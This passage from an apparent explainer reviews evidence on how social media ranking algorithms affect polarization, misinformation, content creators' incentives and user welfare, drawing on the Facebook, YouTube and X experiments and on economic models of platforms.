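Researchers on the project also found less reassuring evidence when they looked at political news links across 208 million US users. They compared who could have seen each link, who did see it and who engaged with it, and found that liberal and conservative audiences became more separate at each step. This analysis covers far more people than the experiments, but it can't cleanly separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of what friends share and what users choose to click.

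### A control group whose feed was changing

Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so the ranked feed in these experiments differed from the usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the report of the chronological experiment did not mention these changes. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

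Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the share under an unaltered ranking would have been about 22% lower than in the chronological feed, or about 32% lower if the changes applied only from 3 November. In either case, the ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by less than the published 40.9%.

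This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the exact start and end dates of most of the changes aren't public. A surge in false claims after the election could also have hidden part of the changes' effect.

The randomisation is still valid, so the experiment correctly compares a chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time. But the objection limits what we can infer about other times. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. An unusually cautious ranking may have done less harm to users' attitudes, leaving less for a chronological feed to undo. The changes also show that an operator who knows about a study can alter the feed during the study, whether or not the study is the reason.

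### What the viewer chooses and what YouTube adds

Partisan recommendations on a video site might reflect the algorithm's tendencies or the viewer's own history. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites one study in which YouTube's recommendations contributed to a political filter bubble and another in which the recommendations seemed to stop reflecting a user's earlier preferences after enough interactions.

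Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the recommender's influence from that of users' own choices in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They programmed bots to watch the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat the bots like that person. One bot then continued to copy the person's choices, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always picking from the recommendations. The difference between the first bot and the others shows the effect of the person's own choices.

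On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the bots that copied real people. The difference was largest when those people watched a lot of partisan content. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video adjusted after roughly 30 videos, though the homepage took longer. These results are evidence against the idea that YouTube pulls viewers into ever more extreme content against their inclinations, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019.

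But bots have no opinions, so the comparison could not measure whether recommendations change people's views. Earlier recommendations had also partly shaped the real viewing histories. If YouTube had introduced someone to a partisan channel two years before and they now visited it every day, the comparison would attribute those visits to the person.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured opinions directly, using a video site they built to look like YouTube. They manipulated its recommendations to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, this changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. The advantage of this design is that the researchers determined how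 partisan the recommendations were, rather than leaving this to depend on participants' past behaviour.

In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, which is too short to tell whether the effects of videos accumulate or fade. In the simplest model of opinion change, each video moves a viewer a fixed fraction of the way toward its own stance. If that fraction were 1%, three videos would close about 3% of the distance, which would be hard to detect, but 500 videos over a year would close 99%. If the effect of each video wore off by the next day, a year of watching would add almost nothing.

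### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the Facebook experiments, researchers switched off ranking for people who were used to a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite, switching ranking on for people who were used to a chronological feed. X lets users choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help.

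The researchers recruited active American users in July 2023, randomly assigned each of them to the ranked feed, which is the default, or the chronological one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had used the ranked feed before the experiment and 1,206 the chronological one. About half of each group had to switch. When asked afterwards, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

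The first three columns of numbers below cover people who started on the chronological feed. The last column covers people who started on the ranked feed and compares those who switched it off with those who kept it. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
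| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Switching on moved a combined index of all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If views followed a bell curve, this would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

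The comparison for switching off had three times as many people, so a small sample alone doesn't explain why it found no effect. Its estimate for the combined index was +0.017, in the conservative direction, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 back to the left, but not a much smaller one.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, which is how coldly people feel toward the other side. Opinions on these issues may still have moved further apart, because the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test differences between parties reliably.

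### What the ranked feed contained

To see what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then classified the posts and the accounts they came from.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
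| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Both feeds had about twice as much liberal as conservative content, probably because 46% of participants were Democrats and only 21% Republicans. The ranking increased the conservative share more than the liberal share, but its largest effect was to replace news organisations with activists and entertainers.

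The ranking raised the conservative share of political posts shown to Democrats from 5.4% to 9.3%, which does not fit a simple filter bubble. Among Republicans and independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. Yet apparently only Republicans and independents changed their opinions, which suggests that receptiveness to a message matters more than the amount of extra exposure. The ranking also favoured activists from a user's own side, and this may have mattered more than the overall mix of posts.

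The experiment doesn't show why X promoted conservative posts. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever gets engagement, which in this setting happened to be more conservative content. On his account, the same algorithm could push users to the left in a country where left-wing posts got more engagement. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend partly on the platform owner's preferences, but they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

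### Why switching off may not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the asymmetry arises because people follow accounts they discover through the ranked feed, and then see posts from those accounts when they return to the chronological feed. In dynamical systems terms, the list of followed accounts is part of the user's state, and changing the feed setting doesn't reset it. The outcome is therefore path-dependent, meaning it depends on the feeds a person has used before as well as the current one.

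Suppose 15% of the posts in someone's chronological feed, which come from accounts they follow, are conservative. The ranked feed directly raises that share by 3 percentage points. Over several weeks, it also leads them to follow accounts that add another 5 points.

| Earlier feed | Feed during the test | From followed accounts | Added by the ranking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 15% | 0 | 15% |
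| Chronological | Ranked | 20% | 3 points | 23% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 20% | 3 points | 23% |
| Ranked | Chronological | 20% | 0 | 20% |

Switching the algorithm on raises the conservative share by 8 points, but switching it off lowers the share by only 3. A researcher who ran only the second test would miss most of the algorithm's effect. If people pay more attention to accounts they chose to follow, the 3-point drop may have almost no influence on their opinions, and the researcher would find no effect on them.

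The data on follows support this explanation. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more likely to follow conservative activists but not liberal ones. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for those who had never switched. This estimate is imprecise because only 599 participants ran the browser extension at that stage, and most of them had started on the ranked feed.

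The survey answers are also consistent with the ranked feed having shifted long-standing users' opinions before the study began, in the same way that it shifted the opinions of people who switched to it during the study. Of those who had used the ranked feed all along, 23.4% called the Trump investigations unacceptable and 41.0% had an unfavourable view of Zelensky. After seven weeks, the people who had switched to it gave similar answers, at 25.2% and 40.9%.

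But the claim that the algorithm's effects persist comes from comparing two different groups, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Those who started on the chronological feed had rejected the default, and they were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The researchers adjusted for such differences and the asymmetry remained, but they concede they can't rule out differences in personality. People who want control over their feed may react more strongly to losing it. New follows may not explain the initial shift in opinions either, because people were reading the ranked feed itself throughout those seven weeks. A stronger test would switch a random group of chronological users to the ranked feed for seven weeks and then switch half of them back.

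Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some indirect evidence that followed accounts influence people's politics, because leaving removes those accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In another, deactivating Facebook before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Deactivation also removes friends' messages, groups and advertisements, so these results don't show that followed accounts were responsible.

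### Effects that on-off tests can miss

If the proposed mechanism is right, the null results from Facebook provide little evidence about the effects that years of ranked feeds had already had. All the participants had used Facebook before the study, and many had presumably found friends, pages and groups through its recommendations. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design can't capture these cumulative effects, although they found no difference between people who had joined recently and those who had joined long ago.

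Multiplying a short-term effect by the length of exposure would also be a mistake. If X's algorithm moved people 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, it would move them almost 0.9 in a year, but the similarity between new and long-standing users of the ranked feed suggests that the effect levels off much sooner.

The choice of outcome can also hide an effect. Several of the measures that Nyhan and colleagues used record how closely people's views match their own political side. If an algorithm moved everybody to the right by 0.1 standard deviations, conservatives would score 0.1 higher on such a measure and liberals 0.1 lower, so with equal numbers of each the average would not change. X's effect on opinions was similar, at least in being one-sided. Affective polarization and party loyalty may also be harder to shift in a few weeks than opinions about a current event, although an experiment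 that re-ranked X's feed according to partisan animosity did change affective polarization.

Even large experiments can miss effects big enough to decide a close election. Nyhan and colleagues calculated in advance that with about 24,000 people, the smallest change in vote choice they could detect was 1.6 percentage points, so they could miss a decisive change of one point.

Averages are even less informative about small groups. If an algorithm moved 2% of users by a full standard deviation and no one else, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is about the smallest change in affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could have detected. They tested 272 combinations of outcomes and subgroups and found nothing, but a test by age or ideology won't find vulnerable people who are scattered across those categories. About a fifth of US Facebook users, nearly 48 million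 people, got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and the researchers say the effects on them need more study. The most affected users may also be the least likely to volunteer. Only 1.3% of people who saw the invitation to the reshare experiment agreed to join, according to Iyer.

Changing the feeds of a few thousand people doesn't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked, so the algorithm still influenced what reached them. The people who write the posts also had no reason to change what they wrote. The treatment group in the like-minded experiment was about 0.005% of Facebook's US users, so a page with a million American followers would have had around 50 followers in that group.

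## How ranking changes what creators make and who stays

If Facebook had ranked like-minded posts lower for every American user in 2020, instead of only for a test group, the owner of a large political page would have lost traffic. She might have started to post something else or stopped posting. Either response would have changed the pool of posts that every feed draws on, including chronological feeds.

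### Why clickbait and quality can rise together

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete to be recommended. Each creator makes one item and chooses two numbers. Quality, q, pleases viewers but is expensive to produce. Gaming, g, stands for cheap tricks such as a sensational headline, which raise engagement but make the item worse for the viewer. In the simplest version,

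engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

benefit to the viewer = q − g/t + α

The number γ is the cost of a unit of gaming and is always less than 1, t is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, and α is what an item made with no effort is worth to the viewer. The platform picks the item with the most engagement among those whose benefit to the viewer is at least zero, because the viewer would refuse the rest. The creator of the chosen item earns 1, and all creators incur their costs whether or not the platform picks them.

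Suppose there are two creators, and t and α are both 1. A creator can then add one unit of gaming before the viewer's benefit reaches zero. Each further unit of gaming needs a unit of quality to offset it, so creators invest in quality in order to game more. No creator will spend more than 1, the most they can earn. Spending 1 produces a quality of 1 and 2 units of gaming if gaming is free, but a quality of only 1/3 and 4/3 units of gaming if gaming costs 0.5 per unit.

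Neither creator can settle on a fixed choice, because the other would add slightly more and win. In equilibrium, both choose at random, and a creator who spends 0.3 wins 30% of the time. The table shows averages for the item the viewer ends up with, calculated from the paper's formulas for this case.

| Ranking by | Cost of gaming (γ) | Quality | Gaming | Benefit to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
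| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| Engagement | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Quality | Any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | Any | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Making it more expensive to game the ranking lowers quality, because creators divert money from quality to gaming. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all viewers are alike, ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality only when gaming is free. They suggest that operators could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, so that creators waste less effort working out what the formulas reward.

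The last column is a reason to be careful with that advice. When gaming costs nothing, engagement ranking produces its highest-quality content, but creators also use enough tricks to cancel the whole benefit to the viewer. When gaming costs 0.5, quality is much lower but the viewer is slightly better off. The viewer does better still with random recommendations, because creators then have no reason to use tricks. This result depends on α. If an item made without effort is worth nothing to the viewer, engagement ranking and random choice both leave the viewer with zero.

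Quality can fall much further when viewers differ in their tolerance. A creator then has to aim at one type of viewer, which makes a large investment hard to recover. If creators can game the ranking for free and viewers fall into ten sufficiently different types, average quality is at most 0.1 under engagement ranking, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. With enough types, engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than quality ranking. A short test would never reveal this, because engagement ranking always gets the most engagement out of existing posts, and the loss comes later, when creators change what they make.

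The model assumes that viewers know what an item is worth to them before they open it, but misleading headlines work because they don't. Operators also can't rank perfectly by quality, since they can't observe it directly. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a rough version based on occasional user ratings might still be worthwhile.

They also used ratings that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users to test one prediction, that quality and gaming go together. They measured gaming by the author's anger and quality by the number of likes. The rank correlation was 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, and close to zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. This is weak support. If people like angry tweets because they share the anger, the same correlation would appear without any difference in quality.

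### Specialists and generalists

Ranking also affects which audience a creator aims for. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) find that whether creators specialise depends on how much users' tastes vary and how steeply costs rise for a creator who tries to please several audiences at once. For example, if football fans and cooks are equally large groups, and a channel for both costs three times as much to run as a channel for either, creators will do better to pick one group.

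*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron and Krauth, 2022) uses a similar game to predict, before an operator launches an algorithm, what creators would make under it. In tests on film and music data, the diversity of the predicted content depended strongly on how much the algorithm explored.

Random exploration gives engineers better data about existing videos, but it could make future videos more alike. If a recommender nearly always shows cooks the videos that suit them best, a creator who is slightly better at cookery than everyone else wins almost all of that audience. If it chooses videos almost at random, being the best match for cooks brings only a few extra views, and creators may gain more by making videos that appeal mildly to everyone.

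### What likes and shares teach people to post

These games assume that creators work out their best strategy, but most people who post have never seen a ranking formula and instead learn from the response they get. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady et al., 2021) found that Twitter users who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later. Experiments in a simulated social network supported the explanation that this feedback teaches people to express outrage.

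People can also learn this way from likes in a chronological feed. But a ranking that shows outrage to more people also brings it more likes and shares, which strengthens the learning. The Twitter audit found that the ranked feed contained much angrier tweets than the chronological one. In August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. He said a recent change had reduced it. Both pieces of evidence concern what the ranking rewarded, and neither shows how much more outrage people wrote as a result.

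Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, extends this argument to false and misleading posts. He describes engagement ranking as a selection environment in which some messages are rewarded, people learn what spreads, and the supply of posts gradually changes. On this view, feeds could cause serious long-term harm even though results are mixed on whether they change people's beliefs in the short term.

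Suppose 4% of posts on a platform are misleading before it introduces ranking. After several years, creators have learned what spreads, and the share is 8%. The ranking also favors misleading posts, so they make up 16% of what people see. Researchers who switch a few users to a chronological feed will find 8% there and 16% in the ranked feed. They will attribute 8 percentage points to the ranking, although it is responsible for 12, including the 4-point rise in what creators post.

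The effect could also go the other way. In Facebook's 2020 experiment, the ranked feed contained less material from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one, though emergency changes may explain part of that difference. A ranking that consistently gives such sources little reach should discourage people from producing misleading posts. Clementson's argument is a reason to measure how ranking affects what people post, but the direction and size of the effect will depend on what a particular ranking rewards.

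### How a small audience loses its favourite creator

Some creators leave when they have too few viewers. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate this with three creators and three groups of users. The numbers under each creator are the value that a member of each group gets from one viewing.

| | Users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
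| Group 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Creator 1 is popular with the two large groups, Creator 2 makes niche content that the small group loves, and nobody much likes Creator 3. Each user sees one item per round. If the recommender shows everyone their favourite, every user gets 0.9, for a total of 189.

Creator 1 then has 200 of the 210 viewings, Creator 2 has 10 and Creator 3 has none. A creator's chance of staying depends on exposure, which is their share of all viewings:

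chance of staying = 1 / (1 + e^(−100 × (exposure − 0.1)))

Under this formula, a creator's chance of staying changes steeply around an exposure of 0.1, where it is 50%. Creator 2's exposure is 10/210, or 0.048, which gives a chance of about 0.5%. Once Creator 2 leaves, Creator 1 is the best option left for Group 3, and the group's benefit falls from 0.9 to 0.2 per person.

The recommender makes no prediction errors and gives every user the best available item. Total benefit falls by less than 4%, from 189 to 182, so an operator who watches only the total might not notice that ten people have lost more than three quarters of their benefit. If those ten leave too, the average benefit per remaining user returns to 0.9.

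### Minimum exposure, impact and opportunity

An operator could try to prevent this by guaranteeing every creator a minimum of something. De Pasquale and colleagues distinguish three quantities. In this example, where each user sees one item, they are:

exposure = viewings / number of users

impact = total value of those viewings / number of users

opportunity = viewings / total value if every user saw the creator's item

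Exposure measures how often people see a creator, and impact measures how much they engage as a result. Opportunity compares a creator's viewings with the demand for their work. If all 210 users saw Creator 1, the total value would be 90 + 90 + 2 = 182. It would be 10 + 40 + 9 = 59 for Creator 2 and 1 for Creator 3.

If the operator wants Creator 2 to have 25 viewings, which would give an 87% chance of staying, the smallest total loss to viewers comes from keeping the 10 viewings from Group 3 and adding 15 from Group 2, whose members each lose 0.5. The table compares rules that apply the same minimum to all three creators. The recommender may split a group at random, so a creator's average number of viewings can be fractional.

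| Rule | Viewings for Creators 1, 2 and 3 | Total value this round | Chance that Creator 2 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 10, 0 | 189 | 0.5% |
| Exposure of at least 25/210 | 160, 25, 25 | 159 | 87% |
| Impact of at least 0.5/210 | 200, 5, 5 | 185 | 0.05% |
| Opportunity of at least 25/59 | 184.6, 25, 0.4 | 181.1 | 87% |

The exposure rule keeps Creator 2 on the platform but also gives 25 viewings to Creator 3, which causes three quarters of the loss. The opportunity rule gives Creator 2 the same 25 viewings with only about a quarter of the loss. It guarantees Creator 3 less than half a viewing per round because there is so little demand for their work, so they will almost certainly leave.

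The impact rule fails badly here. Only Group 3 gets any value from Creator 3, so the recommender can meet the minimum only by taking viewings in that group away from Creator 2, which makes Creator 2 even more likely to leave. A much higher minimum would be impossible to meet, because Creator 3's impact can't exceed 1/210 even if Group 3 sees nothing else. De Pasquale and colleagues note that impact rules tend to be more demanding than exposure rules, because the system has to show unpopular items more often to make up for their low appeal.

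The opportunity rule also has a weakness, because it relies on the recommender's estimates of demand. In the earlier woodworking example, retraining pushed the estimate for the best video in the pool down to zero. An opportunity rule would then not guarantee the video any viewers, whereas an exposure rule would give it some and so produce the data needed to correct the estimate.

De Pasquale and colleagues give two other cases in which an exposure rule might be better. Creator 3 might be the only one who represents some political viewpoint, or might be a beginner who would improve with an audience. Guaranteeing exposure in these cases means accepting less value now in return for a benefit that the current value numbers don't include. An operator can reduce this loss by meeting the minimum over a week or a month instead of in every round.

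### Is the niche creator worth keeping?

De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness to creators can improve a platform's overall performance in the long run. In their example, whether it does depends on how many viewings Creator 2 needs. Each member of Group 3 gains 0.7 per round from having Creator 2 on the platform, or 7 for the whole group. If Creator 2 needs 25 viewings, Group 2 loses 7.5 per round for as long as the support is needed, so the overall total is slightly lower than if Creator 2 had left. If 21 viewings were enough, Group 2 would lose only 5.5 and the overall total would be higher. At 24 viewings, the total is the same whether Creator 2 stays or leaves.

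An operator could still prefer to provide 25. Ten people would keep a benefit of 0.9 instead of falling to 0.2, while the average in Group 2 would drop from 0.9 to about 0.82. The total benefit doesn't justify this choice, so it depends on a judgement about how benefits should be distributed.

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov and colleagues, 2020) describes a recommender that seeks the long-run equilibrium with the highest total benefit to users. In its model, content providers need a certain amount of engagement to remain viable, so the recommender takes into account which providers would survive. It sends some users to their second choice when that keeps a provider whom other users value more. The paper shows that always matching each user with the best current provider can do much worse in the long run. With a sharp cutoff for viability, the method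 would keep Creator 2 if the cutoff were 21 viewings, but not if it were 25.

A platform might also support creators for its own reasons. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, analyse a platform funded by advertising. They find that its best algorithm sometimes recommends content that viewers would be better off not watching, because the attention encourages creators to produce more. The platform doesn't support every creator, and creators face what they call an "attention cliff". More able creators reach audiences beyond their own category. The platform's choices also differ from what would be best for viewers, so the creators it supports may not be the ones users would want to keep.

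### What is known about real creators

Little of this theory has been tested directly. A 2024 survey by Dean and colleagues found that most researchers used models of recommender systems to anticipate or control effects on society, and that there was much less work on monitoring actual effects. Models of viewers and models of creators had also developed largely separately. The correlation between anger and likes is consistent with one prediction of the clickbait game, but it doesn't show that creators changed anything in response to a ranking. Hron and Krauth's audit used real data about films and music but simulated creators.

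Interviews with creators suggest that a single exposure threshold is too simple. In Digiday's *How political creators are juggling platforms to find the three Rs* (2026), Aaron Parnas said he had 450 million views on Instagram in a month and earned nothing from the platform. He evidently considers the audience worth having without pay. V Spehar recommended making videos for YouTube first and then posting clips everywhere else. If reposting a clip takes five minutes, a creator has little reason to leave a platform completely, even when few people there are watching. They may instead stop making anything specifically for it, which a count of active accounts would miss. Digiday interviewed only six political creators, all of whom were still posting, so the article doesn't show why others gave up.

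A better test would guarantee extra exposure to randomly chosen creators and record what they were posting six months later. But creators compete for the same attention, so if an operator gave half of them 10% more views and total views stayed the same, the other half would lose 10%. Researchers who assumed the second group was unaffected would see a 20% gap and overestimate the extra exposure by a factor of two. Giving the guarantee to only 1% of creators would nearly eliminate this problem, but it would not show what happens when every creator knows about the guarantee and plans around it.

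## What a steering objective has to measure

An operator who guarantees small creators an audience, or ranks hostile posts lower, usually gives up some engagement to get something else. To decide whether the trade is worth making, the operator needs a steering objective that includes both. The simplest one is a weighted sum:

J = a·E + b·W + c·D + d·S

E stands for engagement, W for individual welfare, D for diversity and S for effects on society, such as less hostility between political camps. An operator could add a term for fairness to creators. In the invented example below, each term is the change from the current ranking, in standard deviations.

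| | E | W | D | S | J if only engagement counts | J if all weights are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Ranking 2 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

In a sum, a large enough gain in one term offsets any loss in another. With all weights at 1, Ranking 1 would score highest again if it raised engagement by 0.41, even though it did the same harm to users and society. An operator who finds some harms unacceptable can instead set a limit, such as rejecting any ranking with S below −0.05, and maximise the other terms.

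Engagement belongs in the formula because it pays for the platform and partly reflects what people value. It is also the only term an operator can log continuously for every user. The other terms depend on surveys or models, and their errors matter more as the operator tries more rankings. If an operator tests 100 rankings that have no effect on welfare, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the highest-scoring ranking will typically seem to raise welfare by about 0.125.

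### What people choose, endorse and experience

Individual welfare is how well a recommender serves one person, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. An operator could judge it by what the person chooses, by what they endorse on reflection, or by how they fare, including their mood, sleep and health. When consuming content makes people want more of it, they choose more than they would endorse on reflection, as in the model of an impulsive and a reflective self. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measures this gap.

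In 2020, the three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from this time. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still spent 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, because using them less now makes people want them less later.

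The researchers also let a random group set daily time limits, most of which people couldn't override on the spot. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they could simply decide to stop scrolling.

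Habits make a lack of self-control more harmful, since each extra minute today increases the temptation tomorrow. Using a model fitted to both treatments, Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems, people would spend an average of 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, a reduction of 31%. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that the excess is under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

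People's well-being changed much less than the time they spent on the apps. The paid group scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better. Neither treatment had a detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. An operator who measured welfare by happiness might therefore see no reason to help people use the apps less, even though many wanted that help.

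A person's plans may not always deserve priority over their later choices. Someone who plans to spend the evening reading a Russian novel and watches football clips instead may have made a bad plan. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, with volunteers, and its surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use. Offering the feature without that guidance would probably have had a smaller effect. On the other hand, short videos have become far more common since then and may be harder to stop watching.

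In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost Americans $20.3 billion a year, or $4.62 per user every three weeks. They emphasise that people can overuse something and still benefit from it overall. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

All these measures are easy to improve without helping anyone. Average satisfaction rises if unhappy users leave and the operator surveys only those who remain. If an operator assumed that users were content because few of them set time limits, it could improve that figure by hiding the setting.

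### Effects that individual choices miss

Collective welfare is how well a recommender serves everyone it affects, including people who don't use it, once we count what each person's use does to others. For example, a student may value Instagram highly because all her friends use it, but still wish that none of them used it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, put prices on this difference. They write u(1, X) for what a platform is worth to someone who uses it when a share X of other people do, and u(0, X) for what the same person gets from staying off it. If nobody uses the platform, everyone gets zero. There are then two ways to measure its value to a user:

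individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

product market surplus = u(1, X) − 0

Individual surplus compares using the platform with being the only one to leave, while product market surplus compares using it with a world in which the platform doesn't exist. If being left out is painful, u(0, X) is negative and individual surplus is larger than product market surplus. The paper calls it a product market trap when someone's individual surplus is positive but their product market surplus is negative.

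The researchers asked American college students in 2023 how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A computer drew a random offer, and a student selected for the study would deactivate only if the offer was at least as much as they had asked for. Exaggerating doesn't help a student under this rule, because one who would accept $50 but asks for $80 misses out on an offer of $60.

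The students answered for three situations. In the last one, they chose on behalf of all participating students at their university, themselves included.

| What would happen | Average value of TikTok | Average value of Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student deactivates | $55 | $47 |
| The student deactivates after all the others have been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| All participating students deactivate together | −$24 | −$6 |

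The negative averages mean that users would, on average, pay to have everyone deactivate. Individually, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for this. Subtracting the averages gives an implied u(0, X) for TikTok of −$24 − $55 = −$79, the cost of being the only one without it. Students who didn't use TikTok, when asked directly, would have paid $65 on average to have other people's accounts deactivated.

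To check whether students just disliked technology companies, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps. Students wanted to keep the apps, even when the choice applied to everyone.

The exact figures are uncertain. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part. The mass deactivation depended on recruiting two thirds of a university's students, which never happened. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance that it would go ahead at 45% on average. The answers also depended on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether people would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes.

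Individual surplus can rise when nobody is better off, which matters when choosing a steering objective. Suppose a new ranking fills feeds with pictures of parties, so that missing a week becomes $10 more painful, while people who stay on the platform enjoy it as much as before. Their individual surplus, the payment they would require to leave the platform, rises from $55 to $65. *Product market traps in social media*, a 2026 policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, argues for regulating features that work this way.

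The experiment measured the value of whole platforms, so it doesn't show which ranking an operator should choose. An operator could measure more of the effects students have on each other by changing the feed at randomly selected universities and comparing them with universities where it stayed the same. That comparison would still miss effects on people outside the universities, such as voters affected by the result of an election that a false rumour influenced.

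### Variety in a feed

A common measure of diversity is entropy. If p_k is the share of a feed that belongs to category k, then

H = −Σ p_k · log₂(p_k)

Entropy is 0 if every post belongs to the same category, and it is highest when all categories have equal shares. A feed with two posts each about politics, football, cookery, music and travel therefore has higher topic entropy than a feed with eight posts about politics, one about football and one about cookery. This is true even if both political posts in the first feed come from the reader's own side, while the second feed has four from each side.

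| | Entropy by subject | Entropy by political side |
|---|---|---|
| Five subjects, two posts each | 2.32 | 0 |
| Eight political posts, two others | 0.92 | 1 |

A feed can cover many subjects and still contain no opposing views, so an operator who wants people to meet opposing arguments has to measure exposure to those arguments directly.

Entropy also doesn't measure quality. If we replaced all ten posts in the varied feed with spam about the same five subjects, its entropy would still be 2.32. A feed split evenly between posts that say vaccines cause autism and posts that say they don't gets the maximum score for two categories, although the evidence is not split evenly.

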